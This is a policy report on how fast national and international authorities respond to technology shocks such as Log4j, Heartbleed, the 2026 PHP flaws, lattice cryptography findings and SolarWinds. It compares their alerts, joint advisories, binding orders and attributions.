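# How Quickly Regulators Coordinate Across Borders After a Sudden Technology Shock

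## Who responds to a technology shock, and how their speed is measured

A technology shock is a sudden public event that changes what a technology can do or how safe it is, and that requires authorities in several countries to respond. One came on 9 December 2021, when word spread that attackers could take over computers through Log4j, free logging software that developers had built into thousands of other programs. The next day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a brief alert, *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0 to Address Critical RCE Vulnerability Under Exploitation* (2021), urging users to install the repaired version or apply a workaround immediately. Cyber agencies from five countries, including CISA, issued a joint advisory on 22 December, thirteen days after the flaw became public.

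Reaching agreement probably accounts for some of the difference between thirteen days and one, but the two texts also differed in content. The joint advisory, CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, covered two further flaws that came to light on 13 and 16 December. It also recommended a repaired version for older systems that appeared only on 21 December, one day before the advisory itself, so nobody could have published the same document on 10 December. Response times show when authorities acted, but the actions being compared may differ a good deal in size.

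### Who can order what

Four kinds of authority respond: cyber security agencies, financial supervisors and central banks, finance and foreign ministries, and international bodies. They differ most in whom they can give binding orders, which are instructions the recipients must follow by law. Any other instructions they give are advisory.

CISA can bind only civilian agencies of the US federal executive branch. A federal statute authorises its parent department to issue compulsory directives to these agencies, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. CISA's *Cybersecurity Governance* lists two kinds, binding operational directives and emergency directives. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, a binding operational directive that gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous class of security flaw. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security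 Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, telling reporters that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch". CISA offered the directive to all other organisations as a useful model, but a power company or a state government may ignore it.

Deadlines for a single emergency can be short. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA had given federal agencies until 29 October to deal with flaws that attackers had exploited in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web.

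The wording of a statement is a poor guide to its legal force. Two days after the Log4j flaw became public, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that software vendors "must immediately identify, mitigate, and patch" the affected products, but she had no power to make them do so (CISA 2021). Telling an order from advice requires checking whom the statement addresses and what law supports it.

In Britain, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the technical authority, and other regulators do the enforcing. Under the rules Britain adopted to carry out an EU directive on network security, an operator of essential services must report a serious incident to its sector's regulator but is only "strongly encouraged" to contact the NCSC for help. Parliament is revising these arrangements. The House of Commons considered amendments to a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 24 November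 2026, and the bill would widen technology providers' duty to tell customers about incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

In October 2026 the government proposed to limit international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their cyber agencies, which signed the Log4j advisory, are used to trusting one another and share a language, but they have no joint power to issue orders. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cybersecurity advisory on mitigating Log4Shell and other Log4j-related vulnerabilities* (2021) presented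 its recommended steps as voluntary.

Financial supervisors have much more power over private businesses. A bank supervisor can order a bank it licenses to fix its controls or hold more capital, and can penalise it for refusing. Central banks can lend in an emergency, often within hours. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries in the US and Europe coordinated emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts. Chatham House, a London policy institute, attributes the speed of that response to emergency powers that let officials bypass the usual vetoes.

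Supervisors also issue supervisory warnings, which are letters, circulars or statements that tell firms about a risk and what the supervisor expects of them. Several did so after 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A warning may create no new legal duty, but it carries more weight with a bank than a cyber agency's advice does, because the bank knows the supervisor will inspect it later.

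A finance ministry can guarantee deposits or fund a rescue, usually within limits set by parliament, and in many countries it administers financial sanctions. Foreign ministries often handle attribution, an official public statement naming who carried out a cyber attack. An attribution is not binding, but it can be a step towards sanctions, which bind banks and companies within the government's jurisdiction.

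At the international level the power to order nearly disappears. Four bodies matter most for finance:

- The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is where the G20 countries' finance ministries, central banks and supervisors monitor risks to the world financial system. In its charter, the Financial Stability Board (2012) took on the task of coordinating national authorities but disclaimed any intention to create legal rights or obligations. Its members, who come from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, decide by consensus.
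- The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, or BCBS, writes the international standards for banks. It has no supranational authority and its decisions lack legal force. National authorities have to turn them into rules.
- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. It issues warnings and recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why it has not.
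- The G7 Cyber Expert Group coordinates cyber security policy among the financial authorities of the G7 countries. It publishes shared statements and runs exercises. In the latest, which ended on 18 May 2026, ministries, central banks and supervisors rehearsed their response to a large attack on all seven countries at once, according to the Bank of Canada (2026).

The FSB takes time to agree on a standard because it needs consensus among two dozen governments, including China, Russia and the United States, and its charter calls for public consultation on policy proposals. Its chair, who is its principal spokesperson, can comment on a shock long before the members agree on a standard. News reports may credit both the comment and the standard to "the FSB", but they are separate events with separate dates.

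### Day 0

Day 0 is the date the shock became public. Response times are in calendar days from Day 0, including weekends and holidays, because attackers work on those days too.

The choice matters because insiders often know much earlier. Security researchers generally practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that a fix can be ready before anyone publishes the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes a case in which the public learned of the danger 15 days after the first private report. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November. The earliest known exploitation began on 1 December, and the public learned of the danger on 9 December.

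CISA's alert came 16 days after the engineer's report and one day after the public disclosure. The joint advisory came 28 days after the report and 13 days after the disclosure. The delay from disclosure is the better measure of coordination after a surprise because it shows how fast governments moved once everyone could know about the problem. The delay from the report measures how long the world was exposed while somebody knew.

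Even deciding when a danger became public takes some judgement. Apache's volunteers discussed the repair on an open website from 29 November, and on 6 December they posted a trial version of the fixed software, with code anyone could read but no security warning. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack on the messaging service WeChat, and reports of attacks appeared on Twitter. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that somebody had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not verify it. The danger therefore became public on 9 December, although evidence of it had been openly available for over a week.

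The joint advisory gives yet another disclosure date, 10 December, when Apache released the official fix. Counting from that date makes little difference to the advisory's own response time, which becomes twelve days instead of thirteen, but it moves CISA's alert from day 1 to day 0. A one-day error, which a time zone alone can produce, hardly affects the timing of a standard that takes two years, but it badly distorts a comparison of first alerts.

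The public date is also more practical to use, because the date of an announcement or a leak is usually on record. The Board could reconstruct the private phase because it drew on interviews and written answers from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, but few shocks get an inquiry like that.

Counting from the public date makes any authority that had advance notice look faster than it was. If a company briefs one government a month before it announces a dangerous model, that government will seem to respond faster than its neighbours. But a company may know about a problem well before its government does. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba notified the industry ministry about Log4j on 13 December, four days after the flaw became common knowledge.

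### Seven responses

Seven kinds of response recur after technology shocks and usually leave a date behind them.

| Response | What fixes its date | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | A national authority publishes the first official warning about the shock | Cyber agency or supervisor |
| Meeting with firms | Officials meet or call the affected companies, and the meeting becomes public | Cyber agency, ministry or central bank |
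| Parallel action | Authorities in a third jurisdiction take a similar step, with no shared text or decision | Any national authority |
| Joint action | Authorities of three or more jurisdictions issue one text, take one decision or carry out one operation | Allied agencies, central banks or ministries |
| Binding order | An authority issues an instruction that its addressees must follow by law | Supervisor, ministry, or a cyber agency within its remit |
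| Attribution | A government officially names who carried out an attack | Foreign ministry, often with intelligence agencies |
| New international standard | An international body adopts new or revised rules or principles in response to the shock | FSB, Basel Committee and similar bodies |

Responses do not necessarily follow the order of the list. After Log4j, CISA issued an alert on day 1, and Easterly held a conference call with industry leaders on day 4. On day 8, CISA issued a binding emergency directive, which it could do without foreign partners' consent, giving federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. The joint advisory from five countries followed five days later, on day 13.

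Some rows do not apply to every shock. For example, a programming mistake has no attacker for a foreign ministry to name, although the ministry may name people who exploit the mistake. Where a response is possible but has not yet come, we know only the minimum delay.

An action that follows a shock is not necessarily a response to it. The G7 exercise ended 41 days after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, but it does not count as a joint response because the Bank of Canada presented it as the successor to a 2024 exercise and did not mention the model. CISA's Directive 26-04 is harder to classify. AFCEA reported that Butera justified its three-day deadline partly by advances in AI that help attackers find and exploit flaws. But Butera pointed to no particular model, and the directive builds on older ones. It looks like a response to a trend, which has no day 0 from which to measure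 speed.

### Telling parallel from joint action

An action is joint if three or more jurisdictions back a single text, decision or operation. It is parallel if each authority has its own document that it could have published without the others, even if the documents are similar and their dates are close.

The response to Log4j included both parallel and joint action. Before 22 December, the American, Canadian and British agencies had each published their own guidance, which was parallel action. The advisory of 22 December was joint action because all the signatories issued a single text. Eight agencies signed it, but it counts as five jurisdictions because three of the agencies were American and two were from New Zealand. If CISA had published it with only the FBI and the National Security Agency, its two American co-signatories, it would have counted as a national alert.

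This test relies on public evidence, so its errors are mostly undercounts of joint action. For example, if authorities agree by telephone to publish separate warnings on the same morning, those warnings count as parallel because there is no shared text or announced decision.

### What the dates leave out

A fast statement may change very little. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that governments and vendors quickly produced guidance on Log4j, but organisations still struggled because many did not know where in their systems the software was. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, but no authoritative source tracks exploitation across countries and industries, so nobody can say whether the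 quick alerts were the reason or how much harm a day's delay would have done.

If speed is measured only by the date of an international declaration, failed coordination can also look like a success. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a public health emergency in January 2020, early in the pandemic, but governments then responded in different ways, from voluntary measures in Sweden to strict controls in China. Chatham House attributes this failure partly to the WHO having no means of enforcement.

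Sometimes the most important action is not one of the seven. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. Some British hospital trusts had shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough.

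Secret and informal contacts leave no public date. Chatham House describes information sharing during WannaCry as relatively informal, but agile and effective. During the Log4j response, member companies of a CISA partnership gave the agency 17 threat analyses days before publishing them, and some of what they supplied never became public. Foreign agencies presumably exchange material in the same way. The date on a joint advisory is therefore the latest date its signatories could have started working together, and they had very likely been talking for days by then.

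## Alerts and joint advisories about software flaws

A government warning about a software flaw comes late in a process that usually begins when someone finds the flaw and privately emails the software's maker. The maker writes a fix and publishes it under a public reference number. National cyber agencies then issue alerts, some agencies order government departments to install the fix, and in serious cases several countries publish a joint advisory. A delay at any step can hold up the later ones, and the longest delays often come before any government knows about the flaw.

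### From private report to joint text

Coordinated disclosure usually involves an embargo, an agreement between the finder of a flaw and the software's maker to keep it secret until a fix is ready. Companies that build the software into their own products also need the fix early, so an embargo on widely used software includes more people and is more likely to leak. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the Apache Software Foundation judged an embargo on the Log4j flaw impractical for this reason. An embargo by the maintainers of PHP in 2026 lasted about ten weeks.

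Sometimes the maker knows about a flaw but cannot settle on a repair. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one of the two PHP flaws traces back to an external security audit in 2024. PHP's security team decides by consensus, and every option risked breaking existing websites, opening a new way to crash servers, or requiring many add-on developers to change their code. Nobody on the team knew of a way to take over a server through the flaw, so the work stopped and restarted for months.

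A fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who can read changes to open-source code as developers make them and compare the old and new versions of closed software. CISA reported in May 2022 that attackers had worked out flaws in VMware products within 48 hours of the company's updates. The Board suggested that open-source projects may need to publish warnings at the same time as the first visible repair.

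The flaw next receives a public identifier, a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Software makers, security companies and governments use the number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. This step rarely takes long, because large projects such as Apache can assign numbers to flaws in their own software. A flaw can receive two numbers, as Heartbleed did after two teams found it independently in 2014.

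An agency can issue a national alert without any other country's consent, and it can take most of the content from the software maker's own notice. It can also warn people before a fix exists, although it then has little to recommend except disconnecting the affected machines.

A patching order, which requires organisations to install a fix by a deadline, needs a legal basis and usually evidence of danger. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and US federal civilian agencies must fix each one by the date CISA sets. Such an order therefore has to wait until somebody detects an attack.

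Joint advisories are the slowest to publish because every signatory has to approve the wording, while the facts may still be changing. Apache released three more patched versions of Log4j in December 2021, after the first fix proved incomplete and researchers found further flaws. Advice to install the version current on 15 December was out of date three days later.

### Log4j, December 2021

Log4j is software that records messages, such as the text a visitor types into a website. In July 2013, a member of its community asked for a way to fetch data from other computers, and the volunteers who ran the project added it. The new feature created a flaw: an attacker could send a message containing an instruction that made Log4j fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by a suitable expert could have caught the problem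 in 2013, but the volunteers had no money for one.

The Alibaba engineer's report to Apache included a working demonstration of the flaw. Apache's developers had planned to release their fix in the usual way, but brought it forward to 10 December after the engineer told them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat.

The two weeks of private handling probably did little harm. The company that saw the earliest known exploitation, on 1 and 2 December, thought it looked like someone testing the engineer's own demonstration. The Board searched classified and unclassified government information and found no other use of the flaw before 9 December. But less than two hours after publication, one company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable machines, and by the fifth day the internet company Cloudflare was counting 400 exploitation attempts a second. Many of these attempts came from researchers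 checking who was exposed, and defenders had trouble telling the researchers from attackers.

Europe's first alerts came out on the same day as CISA's. CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, published *Java Logging Package RCE Vulnerability* (2021) on 10 December. Financial firms got theirs on 14 December, when Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, published *Warning* (2021), which passed on an alert written by the European Central Bank's cyber incidents team.

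Each EU country appoints a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, and these teams belong to a network. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, provides its secretariat. The network held its first call on Log4j on 13 December and moved to "Alert Cooperation Mode", according to ECSO's *Log4j vulnerability*. On 15 December, according to ENISA's *Log4j vulnerability*, it issued a joint statement with the European Commission, ENISA and CERT-EU, a week before five countries signed their advisory on 22 December.

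ENISA's *Joint Statement on Log4Shell*, which used security researchers' nickname for the flaw, gave an assessment and advice on day 6, a week before the Five Eyes advisory. Joint action was easier here because EU countries share a cyber security law and their network already had a secretariat and an agreed emergency procedure.

CISA had begun working with foreign agencies well before the Five Eyes advisory. On 13 December it opened a public list of affected products, with critical input from the Dutch cyber agency and Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher. When CISA (2021) announced the advisory, it also referred business leaders to a British article on what company boards should ask about Log4j.

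Separately, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 10 December and ordered federal civilian agencies to address it by 24 December. An emergency directive on 17 December added more detailed requirements. Private companies received no order, but on 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, threatened to use its "full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from the flaw.

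The EU network met four times before returning to its normal mode on 12 January 2022. ENISA said one reason for the return was that there had been no large-scale or cross-border incidents.

### What the Log4j review could establish

The US government modelled the Cyber Safety Review Board on the panels that investigate transport accidents, and Log4j was its first case. The Board first met on 25 February 2022 and published its report on 11 July, after a 90-day review. It had no power to punish anyone and relied on voluntary answers. It acknowledged that it had not reached some sectors, including medical devices, and that organisations outside the United States may have had a different experience.

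It remains unclear why attackers exploited Log4j less than expected, partly because reporting exploitation is largely voluntary and many organisations do not collect information about it. The Board was more confident that the organisations that coped well already knew where they used Log4j and had people and procedures ready.

Israel's cyber agency, which saw about three million attempts to exploit the flaw, similarly told the Board that its repairs were quick because it had assigned dedicated staff to the country's critical infrastructure. Britain's NCSC had changed its procedures after serious flaws in Microsoft's email software earlier in 2021. For Log4j it used a new scoring system to decide how much of government to involve and held a live question-and-answer session for the people doing the repairs.

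The Board also looked into China's disclosure rules. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Alibaba told the ministry about the Log4j flaw 19 days after its engineer had told Apache. The press reported that the government then punished the company. The Board asked about this but got no answer, and it found no official public explanation.

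The Board had two worries about such rules. The Chinese government might learn of serious flaws, and exploit them, before anyone has fixed them. And researchers who see a company punished for telling the maker first may stop reporting flaws to makers. The second would do more to slow the international response, because that response depends on someone first telling the maker. But the Board presented both only as concerns, and Log4j is poor evidence for the first, since the ministry heard from Alibaba only after the flaw was public.

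### Heartbleed, April 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. Two computers connected through OpenSSL can exchange short "heartbeat" messages to keep the connection open. The sender states how long its message is, and the receiver sends the same message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single letter and claim it was about 64,000 letters long, and the server would send back the letter along with whatever was stored next to it in memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

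Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, reported the Heartbleed flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014. The project planned to publish a fix on 9 April, but on 7 April it learned that a Finnish company, Codenomicon, had found the same flaw independently. It released the fix that day because two discoveries so close together made a third more likely. Some companies, including Cloudflare, had already protected themselves after a private warning, while others learned of the flaw when the public did.

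The US government's computer emergency team published an alert about Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, on 8 April, day 1. By 9 April, the Canada Revenue Agency had closed its online tax services, in the middle of the filing season. On 10 April, the Canadian government's chief information officer ordered all federal departments to disable public websites running unrepaired versions of OpenSSL, and US financial supervisors told banks to install the fix. The Canada Revenue Agency reopened its services on 13 April and announced the next day that someone had used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers over six hours.

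The US government could not as easily give its civilian agencies an order like Canada's. The law that allows the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives to other agencies dates from December 2014, eight months after Heartbleed. Larry Zelvin, who ran the department's cyber operations centre, told Congress in May 2014 that unclear legal powers had caused unnecessary delays. The department had needed permission from individual agencies even to scan their networks for the flaw.

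Governments do not appear to have issued any joint alert or advisory on Heartbleed in 2014, when several of the bodies that later wrote them did not yet exist. The EU created its CSIRTs Network under a 2016 law, Britain opened the NCSC the same year, and CISA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security date from 2018. Missing institutions therefore explain the lack of a joint advisory better than slow negotiation does.

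There are much better measurements of what happened after the Heartbleed alerts, because anyone could test over the internet whether a server was vulnerable. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) scanned the web repeatedly and estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. Two days after disclosure, 11% still were, but all of the 100 most popular sites had installed the fix. Progress levelled off after about two weeks, and about 3% of the encrypted sites remained vulnerable nearly two months after disclosure.

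After installing the fix, sites also had to replace their encryption keys, because an attacker who had already copied a key could go on using it. Only 10% of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days replaced their security certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the same key, which made the replacement useless.

The same researchers tested whether emailing operators directly led them to fix their servers. About three weeks after disclosure, they took the servers that were still vulnerable and had a contact they could find, emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half, and held back the other emails. Just over a week later, 39.5% of the first group had installed the fix, against 26.8% of the second, so most of the operators who were emailed had still not acted. The flaw had been widely reported for weeks by then, so a general alert evidently fails to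 reach many people who would act on a message about their own machine.

### The PHP flaws, October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. Two flaws in the language, which researchers named PHP2Shell, became public in October 2026. They allowed an attacker to run commands on a web server without logging in, and both were in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request a site receives.

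AI tools helped make an old, stalled problem urgent. Researchers used services from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP's code earlier in the year, and on 11 August someone at Calif, a security company, reported the flaws and demonstrated their full effect. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. OpenAI said that Calif had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to help identify one of them, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026). PHP's maintainers had struggled with the problem since 2024, and now that several teams had found it, it was reasonable to fear that an attacker with similar tools would too.

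The embargo began to fail on 19 October, when rumours appeared on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after the company deleted it. A forum user who didn't know about the restrictions also broke the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. On 20 October, PHP's maintainers announced that they would release fixes for two critical flaws the next day at 14:00 UTC, a day earlier than planned. They said they could not go faster because they were still packaging the fix.

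Early on 21 October, before the official release, the software company Chainguard gave its customers a version containing the fix. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of working attacks justified this. If attackers already know about a flaw, an embargo mainly keeps the fix from the people who need it. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports do not hold up. According to Greig, the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

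The evidence slightly favours the Foundation. The Foundation had monitored the supposed attack programs circulating on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. But Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies recorded attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out. Both reports can be true, because people can send broken attack code to a server. However, Lorenc had to decide before anyone could be sure that the code was broken.

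The best choice for day 0 is 20 October, when the maintainers confirmed the flaws. Counting from the first rumours would add a day to each response time.

CERT-EU warned EU institutions before there was a fix. The web page for its *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) gives the release time as 20:33 on 20 October, although the version history gives 21 October. The advisory told organisations to prepare to install the fix immediately, and to consider disconnecting internet-facing systems from public networks if they could not. It listed PHP's own announcement and two social media posts as sources, which suggests, but does not prove, that CERT-EU had no private warning.

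The PHP fixes appeared at about 13:30 UTC on 21 October. CISA urged everyone to install them at once and said it had not seen any exploitation (Hale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). The US National Security Agency went further and advised taking unpatched servers offline (Rijo, 2026, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*). Luxembourg's cyber risk unit and its financial supervisor published advice the same day (Chronicle.lu, 2026, *CERC & CSSF Issue Advice on Recently Discovered Website Vulnerabilities*). In the earlier Log4j case, the supervisor passed on the European Central Bank's alert on day 5.

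Several European authorities had already gone beyond advice and taken services offline. The Dutch government took down its main public information site, its citizens' portal and DigiD, the system people use to log in to public services. A Finnish government job site became unavailable, the Finnish Food Authority closed some of its services, and the European Patent Office took its website offline. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a researcher's warning that with AI, "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale".

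Canada's tax agency had done much the same in 2014, but attackers had already exploited a flaw in its systems. The Dutch shut their sites with no sign of exploitation. This parallel action cut off public access to the sites to guard against an attack that might not come.

The European Commission, ENISA, CERT-EU, the CSIRTs Network and the cybercrime centre of Europol, the EU's police agency, soon issued a joint statement about the flaws. EconoTimes described it on the morning of 22 October, so it appeared by day 2. The exact day is uncertain because that article seems to be the only report of the statement and doesn't give its date.

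CISA issued its order to US federal agencies only after it had evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaws, which it confirmed on Monday 26 October, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). Both that article and *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) give the agencies' deadline as Thursday 29 October, which matched the three-day limit in CISA's June directive. Researchers had still seen no mass exploitation by 27 October.

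Even so, many servers may stay vulnerable. PHP's maintainers fixed only versions 8.2 and later because they no longer support older ones. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix, according to Greig. A faster alert helps the owner of such a server only if they respond by replacing the software or switching it off.

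### Cryptography warnings, November and December 2026

Some technology shocks cannot be fixed with a software patch. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist future quantum computers. One of its unreleased models had found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Governments had a lot at stake because they had been telling organisations for years to move to lattice encryption.

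The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the move. The assessment is dated November, so the panel almost certainly saw the results before the public did.

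The US standards agency, NIST, responded on 3 December, day 3, saying it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A statement like this takes longer to prepare than an alert about a software flaw, because the agency has to check the mathematics and cannot just repeat the maker's advice to install an update. Three days is quick for such a check, and advance notice may have helped, as it probably helped the panel.

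In the same week, US officials issued a different warning, urging organisations to replace their current cryptography faster because of unpublished discoveries. They said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber agency confirmed the threat and said it was unrelated to Anthropic's papers, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

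Response time is not a useful measure for this second warning, because the public learned of the discoveries from the officials themselves. The alert therefore came on day 0 by definition, however long the governments had known. Outsiders also cannot check how serious the problem is, so companies have been asked to speed up an expensive change on trust. The secrecy protects them from attackers, but it also makes it hard for them to decide which systems to change first.

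As far as is known, neither matter had led to a joint text from three or more countries by 5 December. Only five days had passed since Anthropic's papers, and the EU's statement on Log4j took six, so it is too early to call the response slow.

### Whether warnings have become faster

| Response, in days from day 0 | Heartbleed (7 April 2014) | Log4j (9 December 2021) | PHP (20 October 2026) | Lattice papers (30 November 2026) |
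|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US statement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First US patching order | No clear legal power | 1 | 6 | Does not apply |
| EU joint text | None known | 6 | 2 at the latest | None known by day 5 |
| Five Eyes joint text | None known | 13 | None known by day 46 | None known by day 5 |

National alerts about software flaws have not become faster. The United States took one day to issue an alert in each of 2014, 2021 and 2026, which leaves almost no room for improvement. But the advice has become more drastic. In 2026, CERT-EU suggested isolating systems before a fix existed, and the NSA told people to take servers offline if they had not been fixed.

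CISA took longer to order patching for the PHP flaw than for Log4j, but attackers were already exploiting Log4j on the day it became public, while CISA confirmed attacks on PHP only on day 6. The patching deadlines are a better comparison, and they fell from two weeks for Log4j to three days for PHP.

EU bodies seem to have become faster at issuing joint texts. On 22 July 2025, the same bodies issued a joint advisory on flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to CADE's *EU authorities issue joint warning on SharePoint vulnerabilities and urge immediate action*. Microsoft had warned customers on 19 July that attackers were exploiting the flaws, so the delay was three days, compared with six days in the earlier case and at most two in the later one.

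SharePoint fits this sequence only if the count starts from Microsoft's warning of attacks. Counted from 8 July, when Microsoft disclosed the first two flaws, the advisory took 14 days. PHP was also an easy case for a joint advisory, because the maintainers had announced the hour of the release in advance and the main advice was to install one of four updates. Log4j was harder because it was hidden inside thousands of other products and needed new fixes for weeks. Some of the improvement probably comes from practice, since the network had used the same format before, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of practice from that of easier flaws.

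The Five Eyes provide even less evidence, with one dated joint advisory, on Log4j, and no known equivalent on PHP. Their agencies may have seen no need for a second. The Log4j advisory gathered scattered technical advice that was hard to find elsewhere, but a joint document telling people to update PHP would have added little to the national alerts.

Attackers have been starting earlier. Durumeric and colleagues recorded the first attempts to exploit Heartbleed less than 24 hours after disclosure. Scanning for Log4j surged within two hours of publication, and attempts on PHP began before the fix was out. In 2014, an alert on day 1 reached some defenders before the attackers did, but by 2026 an alert that fast could arrive after the first attempts. Switching off its sites may therefore have protected the Dutch government better than any advisory could.

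## Emergency orders, attribution and sanctions after state intrusions

When a foreign intelligence service breaks into a government's computers, officials have to get the intruder out and decide whether to name it publicly. Containment can start within hours. In the United States, CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect a compromised product without consulting other countries or identifying the intruder. Publicly accusing another state takes months because officials need intelligence they trust, a legal review and, usually, allies willing to speak at the same time.

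After the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020, the US government issued its emergency order on day 0 and formally named the culprit on day 123.

### How governments reach a joint accusation

SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a study of five cyber attacks by a Berlin foreign policy institute, divides the work into technical, legal and political parts.

Investigators collect traces from the affected machines, such as malicious code and network logs, and compare them with the tools and habits of known hacking groups. These traces can be misleading because groups copy each other's code and sometimes plant false clues. Investigators first linked a 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde to Islamic State, but later concluded that Russian hackers had posed as the group. Even after correctly identifying the hackers, officials still have to show that a government directed them.

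Lawyers then classify the attack, because its type determines how the government may respond. International law does not prohibit espionage, although most countries punish it as a crime. Serious sabotage may breach international law and justify countermeasures. A criminal case needs evidence that prosecutors can present in court, which rules out much secret intelligence.

Ministers must decide whether accusing another state is worth the risk of revealing how the government knows and of provoking retaliation. If they go ahead, they usually show their analysis to allies, who can make the same accusation, express support or stay silent. In the EU, the evidence goes to a working party of member states' officials, and formal measures such as sanctions need the agreement of all member states. Only a few member states, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Estonia, can investigate such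 attacks well and are willing to share what they find.

Governments with good evidence of who was behind an intrusion may still take months to announce it. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague as they prepared to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The evidence included taxi receipts the officers had kept and call logs that linked their phones to the headquarters of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Dutch government put them on a plane to Russia but did not tell the public until 4 October, 174 days after catching them. American prosecutors, who had asked the Dutch for legal help in August, charged seven Russian officers the same day. SWP praises the Dutch for their openness and for acting in concert with allies. But the Dutch had known who the officers were almost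 from the start, so the time needed to identify them cannot explain most of the delay.

### SolarWinds: the order

Organisations use Orion, a program made by the American company SolarWinds, to monitor their networks, which gives it access to much of what happens on them. Attackers got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid malicious code in its updates. According to Gray, Bower and colleagues (2020), in *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Federal Agencies*, the company disclosed the attack on 13 December 2020, counted here as day 0.

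CISA issued CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01*| the same night.

US law allows such an order in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, so CISA did not have to establish who was behind the threat. The directive required federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off immediately, and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. Agencies with the necessary skills first had to copy the memory of the machines running Orion to preserve evidence. SolarWinds had no fix ready, and CISA told agencies to wait for further guidance before reinstalling Orion, even once a fix was available.

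This was only the fifth emergency directive since Congress granted the power in 2015, according to CISA (2020).

The directive was too broad, and on 18 December CISA published a shorter list of affected versions and said that the others contained no malicious code. It revised its instructions again on 30 December and 6 January. Agencies that had unplugged a clean version lost a few days of network monitoring, which was tolerable given the need for speed, but a government that accuses the wrong country cannot repair the damage by revising its guidance.

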